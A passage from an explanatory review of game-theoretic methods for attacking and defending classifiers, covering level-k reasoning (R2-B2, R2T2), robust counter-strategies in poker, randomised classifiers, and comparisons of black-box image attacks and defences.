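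These games were close to ideal for the method. The players knew the right settings for the Gaussian process, could average over all 100 actions exactly, and saw every past move and payoff. The player with the higher level also knew its opponent's level.

The opponent's results in the same tests show how a wrong guess can harm a player. A level-1 player facing a level-2 player believes it is one step ahead when it is actually one step behind. If both players have the same payoffs, this mistake doesn't harm the lower-level player, who shares the other player's gain. If their interests are opposed, the lower-level player loses whatever the higher-level player gains.

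That loss was larger when the lower-level player was at level 2 than when it was at level 1. A player gained far more at level 3 against level 2 than at level 2 against level 1, although the lower-level player had underestimated its opponent by two levels in both cases. Dai and colleagues explain that a level-2 player responds to a single move, which is probably the wrong one, while a level-1 player responds to the average of many possible moves. They conclude that level 1 is more robust to errors about the opponent's level when one side's gain is the other's loss.

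Suppose the small game has a third transformation, d3, which lets through 30% of a1 attacks and 40% of a2 attacks. Against a fair-coin attacker it concedes 35% on average, compared with 40% for d1 and 50% for d2, so the level-1 defender plays d3. The level-2 attacker answers with a2, and the level-3 defender answers a2 with d2. If each defender then faces an attacker two levels higher than it expected, the level-1 defender concedes 40% to a2 and the level-3 defender concedes 80% to a1. Averaging over attacks favours a transformation that works reasonably well against all of them, whereas a defender that replies to one predicted attack tends to choose a specialised transformation that may fail against any other.

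This robustness depends on the defender having a good all-round option. In the original game with only d1 and d2, the level-1 defender's mistake raises the attacker's success rate from 40% to 70%.

A player can also overestimate its opponent. When Dai and colleagues kept one player at level 0, the other did best at level 1, as expected. It did worse at levels 2 and 3, but still better than at level 0. Dai and colleagues suggest that even a wrong prediction helps a player avoid actions that are poor against almost any move.

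One of the reinforcement-learning experiments fits this explanation. Two predators chased a prey, which lost points whenever it left the playing area. At level 0 the prey chose its behaviour at random and kept leaving. At level 1 it learned to stay inside, because it lost points for leaving whatever the predators did.

However, this advantage disappears if there are no poor actions to avoid. In the original small game, a level-3 defender who overestimates the fair-coin attacker plays d2 and concedes 50%, while a defender who tosses a coin without reasoning at all concedes only 45%.

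### Preparing for several levels at once

A defender who is unsure of the attacker's level can give each level a probability and choose the reply that does best on average. Suppose the defender gives 50% to level 0, 30% to level 2 and 20% to level 4. The probability of a1 is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 45%. The defender expects to concede 43% with d1 and 47% with d2, so it plays d1.

If the probabilities of levels 2 and 4 change to 40% and 10%, the probability of a1 falls to 35%. This modest change in beliefs that are hard to check means the defender should switch to d2, where it expects to concede 41%.

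Dai and colleagues leave this extension of R2-B2 to future work. It would bring the method closer to the cognitive hierarchy model, in which beliefs settle as the level rises, so the cycle would eventually stop, normally at a fixed move. An attacker who knows the defender's probabilities could still calculate that move and exploit it.

### Mixing the prediction with the equilibrium

The defender can limit the damage from a wrong prediction by sometimes playing its best response and sometimes the equilibrium strategy. In the small game, a defender that predicts a fair-coin attacker could play d1 in half the rounds and toss a coin in the other half, so that it plays d1 three quarters of the time.

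| Share of rounds with d1 | Success of the fair-coin attacker | Success of an attacker who always plays a1 | Success of the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equilibrium) | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 75% (mixture) | 42.5% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| 100% (best response) | 40% | 10% | 70% |

Against the fair coin, the mixture saves 2.5 percentage points and risks 12.5, which is worthwhile only if the defender is very confident. Against an attacker who always plays a1, it saves 17.5 points for the same risk. Hedged prediction is therefore most useful against an attacker with a strong habit.

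Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, developed a more systematic way to make this trade. The player imagines an opponent who must follow the predicted strategy with probability p and can otherwise do whatever it likes. The player then computes an equilibrium of this modified game, and its own part of that equilibrium is a restricted Nash response. In effect, it chooses the strategy s that maximises

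p × (payoff of s against the prediction) + (1 − p) × (payoff of s in the worst case)

If p is 0, the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the prediction.

Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response is the best reply to the prediction among all strategies that risk no more than it does. When p is between 0 and 1, a strategy with an equally good worst case and a better result against the prediction would have a higher total in the formula, so the player would have chosen it instead. An earlier method by McCracken and Bowling searched for such strategies directly, but it was too slow for even moderately large games.

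In the small game, the method switches abruptly between two strategies as p changes. If the attacker is predicted to toss a fair coin, the defender should toss its own coin when p is below 5/6 and always play d1 when p is above 5/6. The three-quarters mixture is as good as these strategies only when p is exactly 5/6. If the attacker is predicted to always play a1, the threshold falls to 5/12. The method is more useful in larger games, which offer many intermediate strategies.

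### The poker experiments

Johanson and colleagues tested restricted Nash responses in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 9 × 10^17 game states. They observed each of seven poker programs, typically for five million hands, and modelled it by counting how often it took each action. Using a simplified version of the game, they then computed a best response to the model and a restricted response that would lose only about 100 millibets per hand in the worst case. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, the standard bet in the early rounds. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

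The table gives winnings in millibets per hand, first against the program each strategy was designed to beat and then on average against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program.

| Target program | Best response against target | Restricted response against target | Near-equilibrium program against target | Best response on average | Restricted response on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
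| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 54 |

Best responses won against their targets and usually lost to the other programs. A60 was a very weak player, yet every best response designed for a different program lost to it. Even a small error in the model was costly. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, but the best response to S1399 won 30% less against S1239 than the strategy designed for S1239. With restricted responses, the corresponding drop was about 5%. (The restricted response to S1239 even beat the "best" response, which was only approximate because it came from a simplified game.)

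The restricted responses also beat every target by more than the near-equilibrium program did. However, their seven averages have a mean of 56 millibets, the same as the near-equilibrium program's average, so preparing for a randomly chosen program was no better overall than playing near equilibrium. The advantage comes from facing the predicted opponent or a similar one.

A player can gain that advantage by learning which response works. In another test, an algorithm chose among four prepared responses according to their results over 1,000 hands. It played two competition programs that had not been used to prepare the responses. With restricted responses, it won more against them than the near-equilibrium program did, but it did poorly against both with ordinary best responses.

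This is encouraging for a defender who has studied several known attacks and then meets a new one. But the new poker programs still played the same game with the same moves, while a new attack on a classifier may use alterations that the defender never modelled.

### Adjusting the hedge during play

The right value of p depends on how well the defender knows the attacker, and that changes as evidence arrives. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, describe a method that starts from equilibrium and moves away from it only when the data reveal a weakness:

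1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in each type of situation.
2. Treat a frequency as a weakness only if its confidence interval is clearly separate from the equilibrium frequency.
3. Build a cautious model from the confirmed weaknesses and compute restricted responses for several values of p.
4. Calculate the worst-case loss of each response, and play it only if the loss is within a set budget.

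The model affects which responses the player considers, but not the calculation of the worst-case loss. A wrong model can therefore reduce the player's winnings, but it can't push the expected loss over the budget, apart from a small numerical error.

Li and Huang tested this in Leduc hold'em, a much smaller form of poker, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Against 24 opponents, the method gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play. A plain mixture, which played the best response to the same model half the time and equilibrium otherwise, gained slightly more, 0.227. But the mixture's worst-case loss was 2.04 chips per hand, almost 14 times the budget.

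The small game shows why a plain mixture can be risky. Suppose the model predicts that the attacker plays a1 43% of the time, just above the equilibrium rate of 41.7%. The best response is to play d1 in every round. If the model were right, this would reduce the attacker's success rate from 45% to 44.2%, but it raises the worst case to 70%. The best response commits fully to d1 however small the expected gain, and a plain mixture includes a proportionate share of that commitment.

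An opponent can also fake a weakness and then attack the player's response to it. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that existing methods of exploiting opponents are often vulnerable to such deception. In Li and Huang's hardest test of this kind, the player lost 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

This safety made the method slow to learn. It found a weakness to exploit in only 13 of the 24 opponents, and its average gain was less than a fifth of what a perfect best response would have earned. Twelve opponents deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations instead of making one obvious mistake. The method responded to one of them after 800 hands and to seven after 5,000. Li and Huang estimate that confirming a change in frequency from 10% to 28% takes about 1,000 observations, which is more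 than many black-box attacks would provide.

The worst-case calculation is also much harder for images. In Leduc hold'em it takes about three milliseconds, because the game has only 288 decision situations. An image defender would have to consider every permitted perturbation, and there are far too many to check one by one.

### Using the attacker's mistakes as a budget

Restricted responses carry some risk from the start. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) looked for ways to exploit an opponent without risking the equilibrium value. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), they had earlier conjectured that this was impossible. Their solution relies on "gifts", moves that lose value for the opponent even against an equilibrium player. The exploiting player tracks the total value of the gifts it has received and risks no more than that.

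The original small game has no gifts. When the defender tosses a fair coin, a1 and a2 both succeed 45% of the time, so neither move is a mistake. Any departure from the coin puts the 45% guarantee at risk, even if the defender is almost sure of the attacker's next move.

Now suppose the attacker also has a poor attack, a3, which succeeds 20% of the time against d1 and 30% against d2. If the attacker plays a3 against the coin-tossing defender, it succeeds 25% of the time, which is 20 percentage points less than the 45% the defender would otherwise concede. In the next round, the defender can risk conceding up to 65% and still average no more than 45% over the two rounds. It could therefore play d1 with a probability of 90%, which would reduce the success rate of a1 to 17%.

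The guarantee applies to the average over all rounds, which may be the wrong measure for security. An attacker who needs only one success could send a3 on purpose and follow it with a2. The defender would keep its average, but the attacker would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.75 × 0.35 = 74%, compared with 70% for two ordinary attacks against a defender who tossed the coin in both rounds.

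These methods also assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. Damer and Gini drop this assumption in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* and choose how much to hedge based on the player's confidence in the prediction and the risk it is willing to accept. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) also covers games with several players. It treats each opponent as following a predicted strategy with some probability and otherwise playing a best response. This would suit a defender whose attackers have goals beyond causing damage.

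### Randomising the classifier

The equilibrium defence in the small game is to choose between two transformations at random, with equal probability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) derives the equilibrium for a defender who chooses a whole classifier. The defender sees activity that may come from an attacker or an ordinary user and must decide whether to flag it. Each type of attack has a reward, which the attacker keeps even if caught, and detection carries a fixed penalty. The defender wants to catch attackers but is also penalised for false alarms.

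Dritsoula and colleagues find that the defender must randomise between classifiers but needs only a small set of simple ones. Each flags any activity whose reward to an attacker would exceed some threshold. The attacker also randomises, mostly imitating ordinary users but choosing only among the patterns of activity with the highest payoff.

Suppose a weak attack earns 1, a strong attack earns 2, and the attacker loses 3 if detected. If the filter always flags strong attacks and never weak ones, the attacker will send weak ones, and the filter will raise false alarms about strong patterns that no attacker uses. To make both attacks equally attractive, the probability of flagging a strong attack must exceed that of flagging a weak one by one third, because the extra reward of 1 is a third of the penalty. The defender therefore uses the "strong only" filter in a third of cases. In the rest,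 it flags either everything or nothing, depending on how common attacks are and how harmful false alarms would be.

This result differs from the earlier one, in which the defender saw the attack before choosing a transformation and so did not need to randomise. Here, the defender sees the activity but cannot tell whether an attacker or an ordinary user produced it.

Dritsoula and colleagues contrast their approach with the 2004 spam filter by Dalvi and colleagues, which computes only best responses, so each side adapts once. An equilibrium defence doesn't have this limit, because neither side can gain by adapting further. However, the defender in this model must know the attacker's rewards, how often attacks occur and how ordinary users behave. The calculation also covers only a finite set of attack patterns that the defender specifies in advance.

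## Tests against black-box attacks on image classifiers

The evidence that R2-B2 can protect an image classifier comes from three experiments that Dai and colleagues published with the method in 2020. The researchers played attackers and defenders of different reasoning levels against each other, then tested the defender against the Parsimonious attack and against attackers that use Bayesian optimisation. In all three experiments, the defender learned from payoffs that depend on the image's correct class, which a deployed defender usually doesn't know.

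### Level against level

The targets were two ordinary neural networks. One classified 99.25% of MNIST digits correctly and the other 92.32% of CIFAR-10 photographs. For the main results, the researchers took one correctly classified image from each dataset and played 150-round games on it. They played each game ten times from different random starting moves.

At level 0, both players used random search on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the researchers ran the games once with random search and once with GP-MW, which gradually shifts towards moves that would have done well. The table gives the average number of successful attacks in 150 rounds.

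| Attacker | Defender | MNIST, random search | MNIST, GP-MW | CIFAR-10, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Level 0 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 70.1 |
| Level 0 | Level 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 25.2 |
| Level 0 | Level 1 (R2-B2-Lite) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 29.7 |
| Level 2 | Level 1 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 70.9 |
| Level 1 | Level 0 | 12.8 | 6.0 | 113.1 |
| Level 1 (R2-B2-Lite) | Level 0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 99.7 |
| Level 1 | Level 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 54.0 |

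On CIFAR-10, a level-1 defender reduced the average number of successful attacks from 70.1 to 25.2, a 64% drop. When the attacker moved to level 2, the number rose to 70.9, which eliminated the benefit. A level-2 defender reduced a level-1 attacker's successes by 52%, from 113.1 to 54.0. The MNIST results follow the same pattern, but some of the numbers are too small to compare. For example, averages of 0.8 and 0.9 over ten games differ by only one successful attack in total.

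The top row shows results for a level-0 defender, which transforms the image at random and, on CIFAR-10, may change each pixel by as much as the attacker may. The defender's own changes could therefore have caused some of the 70.1 errors. Dai and colleagues don't report how often random search fools the classifier when no defender transforms the image, so the fall to 25.2 is an improvement on random transformation but not necessarily on having no defence.

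Counting successful rounds also understates the risk for somebody who can't tolerate a single error. With 25.2 successes in 150 rounds, about one attack in six succeeds. If every round were equally risky, an attacker who needs only one wrong answer would get it after about six rounds on average, compared with about two against the random defender. The protection was more complete on MNIST, where GP-MW averaged 0.4 successes per game against the level-1 defender, or four in ten games, so at least six of those games had none.

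The table has no results for a level-1 defender against a level-1 attacker, for a level-2 defender against random search or a level-2 attacker, or for any level-3 player. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's level would need the missing results to choose between levels 1 and 2.

### What the level-1 defender had to predict

In these games, the level-1 defender averaged over possible attacks instead of replying to the particular attack in that round, so the experiment tests prediction. But there is very little to predict against random search, because every perturbation in the permitted range is equally likely in every round. Once the defender knows the payoffs, its best reply is the same transformation every time.

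The defender therefore probably learned a fixed correction for one image. For example, it could shift the image's compressed code further into the region that the classifier assigns to the correct class, which would help against almost any perturbation. It could learn the direction of that shift from the payoffs, because they depend on the correct class. This is an inference from the design, since Dai and colleagues don't report which transformations the defender chose.

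The MNIST games with GP-MW are a better test because the attacker's probabilities change as it learns. The level-0 defender also learns in these games, but without modelling the attacker. Replacing it with a level-1 defender reduced successful attacks from 4.3 to 0.4. However, predicting the attacker's moves may explain only part of this reduction, because GP-MW behaves much like random search early in a game. The experiments didn't include a fairer comparison with a defender that had the same surrogate model but ignored the attacker and learned which transformation worked best.

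The same doubt applies to the attacker's recovery at level 2. Unlike random search, a level-2 attacker learns from earlier rounds and can work out the defender's next reply. If the level-1 defender was repeating nearly the same transformation, an attacker that only learned from feedback might have found a way past it without simulating the defender. The rise from 25.2 to 70.9 doesn't show how much each ability contributed.

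### One image or several

The two images in the main results were not typical. Dai and colleagues picked them so that attack and defence would be about equally difficult, which makes the effects of both easier to see. They also played the games on 30 randomly selected MNIST images and nine from CIFAR-10, five times each, with these average numbers of successful attacks:

| Attacker | Defender | 30 MNIST images | 9 CIFAR-10 images |
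|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Level 0 | 20.4 | 32.9 |
| Level 0 | Level 1 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| Level 0 | Level 1 (R2-B2-Lite) | 11.0 | 21.0 |
| Level 2 | Level 1 | 12.4 | not reported |
| Level 1 | Level 0 | 23.0 | 43.0 |
| Level 1 (R2-B2-Lite) | Level 0 | 21.3 | 38.8 |
| Level 1 | Level 2 | 7.9 | not reported |

Level-1 defence was also effective on larger sets of images. It reduced successful attacks by 63% on the nine CIFAR-10 images, almost the same as on the chosen image, and by 52% on the 30 MNIST images. R2-B2-Lite reduced them by only 36% on the nine CIFAR-10 images, compared with 58% on the chosen one.

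The evidence for the level-2 attacker's success is much weaker. On the 30 MNIST images, moving to level 2 raised the number of successful attacks from 9.7 to 12.4, which reversed only a quarter of the defence's gain, whereas on the chosen images it had reversed all of it. Dai and colleagues report no level-2 games on the nine CIFAR-10 images, so the return to 70.9 comes from a single photograph.

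The paper gives two possible reasons for the weak result on MNIST. The digits may be easier to defend than to attack, and the level-2 attacker may prepare for the wrong reply because it has to estimate the defender's move from a sample of simulated moves. On MNIST, the level-2 attacker's successes rose from 2.6 with 200 simulated moves to 3.0 with 500 and 3.3 with 1,000. This gives the second explanation some support, but the numbers and the differences between them are small.

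The result is not really a deviation from Theorem 3, although Dai and colleagues also describe it as one because the level-2 attacker had fewer successes (12.4) than the attacker had when both players were at level 0 (20.4). The theorem limits the attacker's regret against the transformations it actually faced, and doesn't cover how those compare with the transformations of a random defender.

An average over images can hide large differences between them. On the chosen MNIST image, random search succeeded 2.6 times against the random defender, but the average over 30 images was 20.4. If the classifier got four images wrong in every round and the other 26 always right, the average would be 20. Without results for each image, we can't tell whether the defence helped most of them a little or a few vulnerable ones a lot.

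### Parsimonious against a defender

The second experiment used an attack that other researchers had designed. Dai and colleagues first ran Parsimonious on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, allowing it to change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. From the images that it beat within 500 rounds, they selected 70 at random and attacked them again with a level-1 R2-B2 defender in place. The results were:

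- **53 images (76%):** no attack succeeded.
- **10 images (14%):** the attack succeeded, but needed over 3.5 times as many queries on average.
- **7 images (10%):** the attack succeeded while the defender was still making its initial, exploratory moves.

Parsimonious therefore still beat 17 of the 70 images, about a quarter. That is a large improvement, but the selection of images favours the defence. The test included only images that the attack could beat without the defence, so it would have missed any other images that the defender's transformations made vulnerable.

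The attack was also short. Dai and colleagues allowed fewer queries and larger perturbations than the attack's designers, Moon and colleagues, had, because they thought a defender would easily notice a long attack. In their CIFAR-10 test, Moon and colleagues gave Parsimonious up to 20,000 queries per image, limited it to changes of about 0.03, and used a network trained to resist attacks. It succeeded on 48.0% of 1,000 images. The successful attacks took a median of 356 queries but a mean of 1,261, so some must have taken thousands. Nobody knows how many of the 53 protected images that withstood the short attack would have withstood a longer one.

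A more basic problem with the experiment as a test of level-k reasoning is that the defender saw the attacker's move before choosing its own. It chose a transformation for each image after receiving it, and would have chosen the same one if a completely different program had sent the same image after the same history. Parsimonious is predictable when its random seed is fixed, but the defender didn't need to predict it. The experiment tests whether a defender that sees each query and learns the true payoffs can choose good transformations.

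Even that may not explain the whole result, because almost any transformation that varies between queries could disrupt the Parsimonious attack. The attack selects which blocks of pixels to raise by comparing the classifier's loss on queries that differ in a single block. If the transformation changes too, the difference in loss no longer depends only on that block, and the attack may keep a useless block or reject a useful one. A defender that transformed images at random would cause the same errors.

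There is some evidence for this in another comparison. In the setting of the first experiment, Dai and colleagues played Parsimonious against a defender using random transformations:

| Attacker | Successful attacks in 150 rounds |
|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 27.6 |
| Random search | 70.1 |
| Level-1 R2-B2 | 113.1 |

They compare the first and last figures to show that R2-B2 is also the better attacker, though they acknowledge that Parsimonious may have done badly largely because it doesn't account for a possible defender. The middle figure is more surprising because Parsimonious, a carefully designed attack, had far fewer successes than random guessing. This suggests that the random transformations were misleading it.

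The comparison is not quite fair to Parsimonious. It is designed to find one adversarial image with few queries, many of which only test the effect of a block, whereas the table measures how often an attacker fools the classifier. Random search also altered the images through the autoencoder, while Parsimonious normally changes pixels directly. Still, the 70-image experiment needed a random defender as a control. Without one, there is no way to tell how many of the 53 images R2-B2 saved by choosing good replies and how many merely by changing its replies.

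### Attackers that use Bayesian optimisation

In the third experiment, the attacker used Bayesian optimisation to search for the perturbation with the highest attack score. One version used GP-UCB and the other Thompson sampling. Dai and colleagues report the average number of successes in 150 rounds, with and without an R2-B2-Lite defender:

| Attacker | No defender | R2-B2-Lite defender |
|---|---|---|
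| GP-UCB (deterministic) | 67.0 | 0.7 |
| Thompson sampling (randomised) | 70.1 | 0.8 |

These are the strongest results of the three experiments, and this time the comparison is with an undefended classifier. The defender also had to predict the attacker's perturbation. It could compute the exact perturbation from GP-UCB, but for Thompson sampling it had to rely on its own draw. The defender responded to the image it had received in only one of the three attacks from outside the level-k recursion, Parsimonious.

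Randomising should have helped the attacker, because the defender was preparing for a perturbation that the attacker probably hadn't chosen. In the small game, a defender who replies to the wrong attack lets 70% or 80% of attacks through. Here the randomised attacker had 0.8 successes and the deterministic one 0.7. Dai and colleagues don't discuss why the two are so close, so any explanation has to be inferred from the design and their other results.

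The real and simulated draws may usually have been similar, as Theorem 4 implies they would be if Thompson sampling soon concentrated on a few perturbations. But an attacker who almost never succeeds has few successful perturbations to concentrate on. The defence may therefore have kept Thompson sampling exploring, in which case the draws would have stayed far apart.

It seems more likely that exact prediction wasn't very important, because a transformation that works against one perturbation of an image often works against others. The first experiment supports this. In it, R2-B2-Lite replied to one simulated draw from random search, which is usually far from the real attack and doesn't get closer over time. On the chosen CIFAR-10 image, it still reduced successful attacks from 70.1 to 29.7, close to the full method's 25.2. If a reply to the wrong perturbation can prevent more than half of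 the successes, keeping the draw secret gives the attacker only limited protection.

Both attackers also had a handicap that randomising doesn't remove. Their surrogate models predicted the attack score from the perturbation alone. When the defender changed its reply from round to round, the same perturbation could score well in one round and badly in the next. A model that leaves out the defender can only fit this variation as noise or as a property of the perturbation, which misleads the attacker about what to try next.

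To help separate these explanations, a control experiment could have the defender reply to perturbations drawn from an unrelated distribution instead of a copy of the attacker's algorithm. If the number of successful attacks rose towards 70, most of the protection would be coming from the copy, but if it stayed near 1, prediction would be contributing very little. One set of synthetic games gave a player the wrong model of its opponent's level-0 strategy. The image experiments included mistakes about the opponent's level, but not a wrong copy of its algorithm.

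### Stronger attacks since Parsimonious

Parsimonious was already losing its lead when R2-B2 appeared. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced a simpler method that starts by adding vertical stripes to the image. It then changes the colour of a randomly placed square by the maximum amount allowed, and keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to an error. The squares can be anywhere, whereas Parsimonious works on a fixed grid.

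On an ImageNet classifier, with the same 0.05 limit and up to 10,000 queries, the new attack failed on 0.3% of images and Parsimonious on 1.5%. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries with the new attack and 722 with Parsimonious, and the medians were 24 and 237. Over the first 200 queries, the new attack also did better than an attack based on Bayesian optimisation.

Square would be a useful opponent for R2-B2 because it is random but still learns from feedback. A defender without the seed can't predict where the next square will fall, but it can know the current image, the square's size and the probability of each position. A level-1 reply is therefore possible in principle, but it would have to work against a great many possible squares at once.

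More recent attacks are faster still. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) compares Square with a new method called RIBA on 9,498 CIFAR-10 images, with no defence and each pixel changed by at most about 0.03. Both attacks fooled the classifier on every image, Square in a median of 67 queries and RIBA in 50. A defence that learns during the attack, such as R2-B2, therefore has little time to find a good transformation. Against Parsimonious, R2-B2 lost seven images before it had finished exploring.

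### How later tests compare

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the R2-B2 image experiments, and recent comparisons of defences have left R2-B2 out. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) tested a new defence alongside five older ones, but not R2-B2. It used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, allowed 1,000 queries per image, and measured how much accuracy each defence lost on clean images.

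The paper's own method, the Gradient Confusion Defense, changes the probabilities that the classifier returns, not the input. A black-box attacker makes small changes to the image, watches how these probabilities respond, and follows the changes that seem to help the attack. The defence calculates which direction would actually help, then adjusts the probabilities so that the attacker follows a different one. It keeps the most likely class the same, so clean accuracy is unaffected.

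The table gives, for each of three of the attacks, the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded when it could change each pixel by at most 0.05. AAA is an older defence that also adjusts the returned probabilities to mislead the attacker.

| Defence | Square | Sign | Bandit | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% | none |
| Random noise added to the image | 80.5% | 66.5% | 41.5% | 1% |
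| Random noise added to the output | 64.1% | 38.8% | 47.7% | 0.6% |
| Random scaling of the output | 47.3% | 21.1% | 25.1% | none |
| AAA | 43.4% | 32.1% | 38.1% | 0.1% |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.7% | 14.5% | 28.1% | none |

The 30.7% for Square is not directly comparable with the 24% of images on which Parsimonious beat R2-B2. The R2-B2 defender learned from the correct labels, faced an older attack with half as many queries, and was tested on 70 images instead of 1,000. The later test does show that disruption alone can be effective. Adding a little random noise to each image, with no knowledge of the attacker, reduced the success rate of the Bandit attack from 98.0% to 41.5%, though it worked much less well against Square. A random defence is therefore a serious rival to R2-B2 only against some attacks, so a fair test would need several attacks and a random control.

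Gradient Confusion also tended to lose images early, as R2-B2 did with seven. Square's successful attacks against Gradient Confusion took an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 against the undefended classifier. Misleading the attacker's search doesn't help if one of the first few guesses succeeds. A defence that needs time to learn has the same difficulty, unless it has already learned something useful from other images.

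R2-B2 has a potential advantage over defences that adjust only the returned probabilities. Gradient Confusion, for example, makes no difference to an attacker who uses only the final label. R2-B2 transforms the image itself, so it can correct the label and could in principle work against such an attacker. Dai and colleagues tested it only against attackers who received the probabilities.

Tests are now also expected to assume a better-informed attacker. Neither Parsimonious nor the Bayesian-optimisation attackers took the defence into account. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which introduced the random scaling in the table, the attacker knows everything about the defence except the random number used for each reply. That attacker may also send up to 10,000 queries per image, 20 times the length of Parsimonious's attack on R2-B2.

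## Protecting a model while it is being trained

R2-B2 protects a classifier that has already been trained. An attacker can also act earlier, by altering the training images so that the model later makes mistakes on unaltered ones. *Recursive reasoning-based training-time adversarial machine learning* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2023) applies level-k reasoning to this problem, using a method called R2T2. Four of the paper's five authors had also worked on R2-B2.

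### One batch at a time

In R2T2, a central server trains a model on images that arrive from outside in small batches. The attacker alters each batch on its way to the server. The defender sees the altered images but not the originals, and alters them again. The model then takes one training step on the result. Nobody changes the labels. The attacker must keep its changes too small to notice, in case a person inspects the images, and the defender keeps to a similar limit. If that limit is ε, then:

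- the defender receives x′ = x + ε × δ(x)
- the model learns from x″ = x′ + ε × σ(x′)

The attack δ and the correction σ are patterns of pixel changes, each with a length of at most 1. The training step moves the model's parameters from θ to θ − η × ∇L(x″), where L is the model's loss on an image, ∇L is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and η is the step size.

Both sides measure their success on a validation set of clean, correctly labelled images that the attacker can't alter. The attacker's payoff U is the rise in validation loss over the training step, and the defender's payoff is −U. Over a training run, these changes add up to the total change in validation loss. But the two sides may not know which batches are still to come, so each tries to maximise its payoff in the current step.

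### What a level means in R2T2

In R2T2, as in R2-B2, a level-k player best-responds to an opponent at level k − 1. A level-k player in R2T2 can also use gradients only up to order k and treats all higher ones as zero. Chen and colleagues chose this limit because each further order takes far more computation, so a player's level reflects its computing budget. A level-0 player has no gradients to use and does nothing.

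A level-1 player can use a simple approximation:

U ≈ −η × (training gradient · validation gradient)

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, which means that learning from the image also helps on the validation set. The attacker changes the image to make the gradients disagree, and the defender changes it to make them agree:

- level-1 attack: δ(x) = unit[∇ₓU(x)]
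- level-1 defence: σ(x′) = −unit[∇ₓU(x′)]
- in both, ∇ₓU(x) = −η × B(x) × Σ ∇L(z)

The sum runs over the validation images z, and unit[·] rescales a pattern to length 1. The matrix B(x) gives the effect of each pixel on the training gradient. B is a second derivative, but the paper counts it as first-order because it involves only one derivative with respect to the pixels and one with respect to the parameters. The two formulas differ only in their sign and starting image, and neither contains a prediction of the other side's move.

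A level-1 player uses the slope of the validation loss at the model's current parameters. But the training step changes the parameters, and the slope may be different afterwards. A level-2 player uses the curvature of the loss to correct for this.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has to learn a single number. Each training example is a number x, and a training step multiplies the model's remaining error by 1 − 2ηx². With their step size of 0.2 and a perturbation limit of 0.1, the size of the error after one step is:

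| | x reduced by 0.1 | x unchanged | x increased by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 1** | 68% | 60% | 52% |
| **x = 2** | 44% | 60% | 76% |

When x is 2, the step overshoots the right answer, so a larger x makes things worse. The level-1 defender always increases x, which helps in the first row but hurts in the second. The level-2 defender takes the overshoot into account and reduces x whenever x is above about 1.58. The attacker does the opposite at each level.

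For large networks, no practical formula gives the best move at higher levels, so the players search for it in small steps. The attacker starts with no attack and no defence, then repeats the following:

1. Adjust the simulated attack in the direction that raises the validation loss, given the current simulated defence.
2. Adjust the simulated defence in the direction that lowers the loss, given the new attack.
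3. Shrink either pattern if it has become longer than 1.

The number of steps needed grows exponentially with the level in the paper's analysis. The paper's convergence proof also assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), which isn't generally true of neural networks.

The defender's search is simpler. It starts from the image it received and repeatedly adjusts its correction to lower the validation loss. It doesn't simulate the attacker, because the attack is already in the image. So a level-4 defender in R2T2 calculates more carefully than a level-1 defender but makes no deeper prediction about its opponent. In Dai and colleagues' work, by contrast, each further level simulated one more reply. R2T2's results are therefore weak evidence that predicting an attacker works, even if the defence succeeds.

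### Results on CIFAR-10

The main tests used a network with about a million parameters. The table gives its accuracy on clean test images after training with each combination of attacker and defender.

| | No defence | Level-1 defender | Level-2 defender | Level-3 defender | Level-4 defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 73.8% | 71.1% | 74.0% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
| **Level-1 attacker** | 17.1% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% | 56.3% |
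| **Level-2 attacker** | 14.9% | 51.1% | 53.5% | 54.5% | 55.9% |
| **Level-3 attacker** | 14.8% | 48.8% | 54.0% | 51.9% | 55.4% |
| **Level-4 attacker** | 12.8% | 48.6% | 52.1% | 52.6% | 55.3% |

Without an attack or a defence, accuracy was about 74%. The level-1 attack reduced it to 17.1%, not far above the 10% that guessing would give, and the level-1 defence brought it back to 55.3%. Averaged over all five rows, the level-1 defence added 28 percentage points, and raising it to level 4 added less than 5 more. Small differences between neighbouring cells may be due to chance, since five runs with no attack or defence in a separate comparison had a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

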